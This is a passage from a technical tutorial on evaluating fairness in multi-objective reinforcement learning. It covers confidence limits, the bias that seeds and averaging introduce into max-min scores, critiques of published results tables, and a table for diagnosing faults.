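A designer who mainly wants a guarantee can calculate a one-sided 95% lower limit for each objective's mean and report the lowest of these limits. This needs no correction for the number of objectives, because the lowest limit can't be above the limit for the objective with the lowest true mean. With a standard error of 88, each limit is about 145 below the sample mean. Reporting the lowest of the K upper limits does need a correction, because any one of them could be too low by chance.

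Noise also exaggerates the spread between objectives. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that the variance between groups' measured scores exceeds the true variance, on average, by the mean of the squared standard errors. For the four equally served roads, the measured variance would average about 7,800 although the true variance is zero. Subtracting the mean squared standard error corrects this bias if the scores are independent. For objectives measured in the same runs, the designer should also add back the average covariance between pairs of mean scores.

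Lum and colleagues also warn against simple bootstrap intervals, which are computed by repeatedly resampling the recorded data. Resampling adds noise to the noise already in the data, so the intervals for the spread are too high. Their method corrects for both sources of noise. On a standard income dataset, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant were no longer significant after the correction.

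### The seed trap

Researchers usually train an algorithm several times with different random seeds, and each seed produces a different policy. Suppose one seed produces "always a1", with mean return vector (30,0), and another produces "always a2", with mean return vector (0,30). Averaging these vectors before taking the minimum gives 15, even though each policy's own minimum is 0.

The table shows how this differs from turn-taking between runs. Each row describes a set of policies from an even number of seeds, with γ = 0.9.

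| Trained policies | Mean of the minima | Average of each policy's lowest mean | Lowest mean after averaging over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All toss a fair coin at every step | 12.2 | 15 | 15 |
| All toss one coin per run | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Half always take a1, half always take a2 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| All always take a1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers never fall from left to right, again by Jensen's inequality. A rise between the first two columns of numbers means that the worst-served objective changes from run to run, and a rise between the last two means that it changes from policy to policy. The last column is right only for a designer who will rotate between all the trained policies. Anyone else should look at the middle column, and at the worst policy as well as the average.

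Training with only a few seeds may not reveal that some runs end in a one-sided policy. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* used between 5 and 20 seeds, depending on the test. If a fifth of all training runs ended in such a policy, the chance of seeing none would be 33% with 5 seeds, 11% with 10 and 1% with 20.

Choosing the settings with the highest measured score creates a bias in the other direction. If 63 combinations of settings were equally good and each measured score had a standard error of 50, the highest score would be about 117 too high on average. *[Re] FairDICE* (2026), a replication study, avoids this bias by training each combination with ten seeds, using five to choose the settings and reporting results only from the other five.

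### What the published tables can show

In their 2024 results, Park and colleagues took the minimum after averaging over five seeds. Their traffic results also came from the 32 most recent training episodes, not from a separate test of a frozen policy. At 300 steps each, these episodes cover about the last tenth of the 100,000 training steps, so the figures average over changing policies as well as over seeds. They show that the method balanced the four roads on average across five training runs, but not that any single policy balanced them.

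Byeon and colleagues calculated their traffic results both ways, and the difference is largest in the test with 16 lanes:

| Method | Minimum for each policy, then average | Average over policies, then minimum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARAM | −15,043 | −14,399 | 644 |
| ERAM | −17,334 | −15,259 | 2,075 |
| Min-DQN | −17,792 | −16,477 | 1,315 |
| PPO on the current worst objective | −21,663 | −19,569 | 2,094 |
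| 2024 method | −23,663 | −17,754 | 5,909 |
| DQN on the average reward | −27,499 | −27,499 | 0 |

On the worst objective, the 2024 method does better than PPO in the second column of results but worse in the first. A difference of zero between the two columns means that the same lane was worst in all five policies, so the policies are consistent with each other but not very fair to that lane.

Part of each difference is probably noise. The first calculation takes the minimum of means from 32 episodes, while the second uses means from 160. In the example with four equally served roads, the larger sample alone would change the bias from −91 to −41, even if all five policies were identical. More test episodes would reduce the bias of the first calculation.

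The 2026 paper by Park, Nam and colleagues is harder to interpret. Its tables list a single "minimum return", averaged over five seeds, with no indication of whether the minimum or the average was taken first. They also omit each objective's mean and the variation between seeds. Without the variation, a reader can't tell whether the max-min method's 3% lead in the building test is due to chance.

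The order of averaging and taking the minimum matters even more in the building test, because each evaluation was a single episode. Taking the minimum within each evaluation and then averaging would estimate the expected minimum, whereas the paper's objective is to maximise the minimum of expected returns.

None of the three papers reports the mean of the minima over runs, so their results give little information about how the worst-served road fares on a single day. The 2020 study by Siddique, Weng and Zimmer is a better example of how to test a policy. They ran each trained policy 50 times, calculated the Gini welfare of its mean returns, and showed how the scores varied across policies. Also calculating the welfare of each run and averaging the results would cover the other criterion with no extra simulation.

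### Finding the fault

When the results are disappointing, the pattern often points to a cause.

| Symptom | Possible cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The policy is balanced in testing but one-sided in use | The deployed software always takes the most probable action of a mixed policy | Run the frozen policy both ways and compare the objectives' means |
| One objective keeps nearly all the weight, but its return doesn't rise | No policy can improve that objective | Train an agent on that objective alone |
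| The returns are equal, but users see a clear imbalance | The rewards use different units | Compare each mean with the best return from training on that objective alone |
| The training score rises, but the lowest mean doesn't | The algorithm maximises a substitute | Score several saved policies by both measures and compare the rankings |
| The average over recent episodes is balanced, but the latest policy isn't | The weights overshoot, and the policy keeps switching sides | Freeze several successive policies and test each one separately |

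A small difference in action probabilities is enough to cause the fault in the first row. A policy that takes a1 with probability 0.51 and a2 with probability 0.49 has expected returns of (15.3, 14.7). If the software always takes the more probable action, the expected returns become (30, 0).

A large weight on an objective is a warning sign if its return doesn't improve in response. A large weight can also be correct. In the earlier example with rewards of (0.01, 100) and (1, 1), the correct weight on the first objective is about 0.99. If an agent trained only on the objective that isn't improving does no better, the designer can remove that objective from the minimum or choose a welfare function that still counts the others. The single-objective agent may itself have trained badly, so a simple hand-written policy is a useful second check.

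A policy trained on a substitute criterion can do poorly because training failed rather than because of the criterion. In a Four-Room test by Byeon and colleagues, min-DQN had a minimum expected return of 0.02, compared with 0.12 for DQN on the average reward and 1.80 for ARAM. Its expected minimum can't have been higher than 0.02 either, so training failed by both criteria. If the expected minimum had been high for the task but the minimum of expected returns well below what other methods reached, the choice of criterion would have been the more likely cause.
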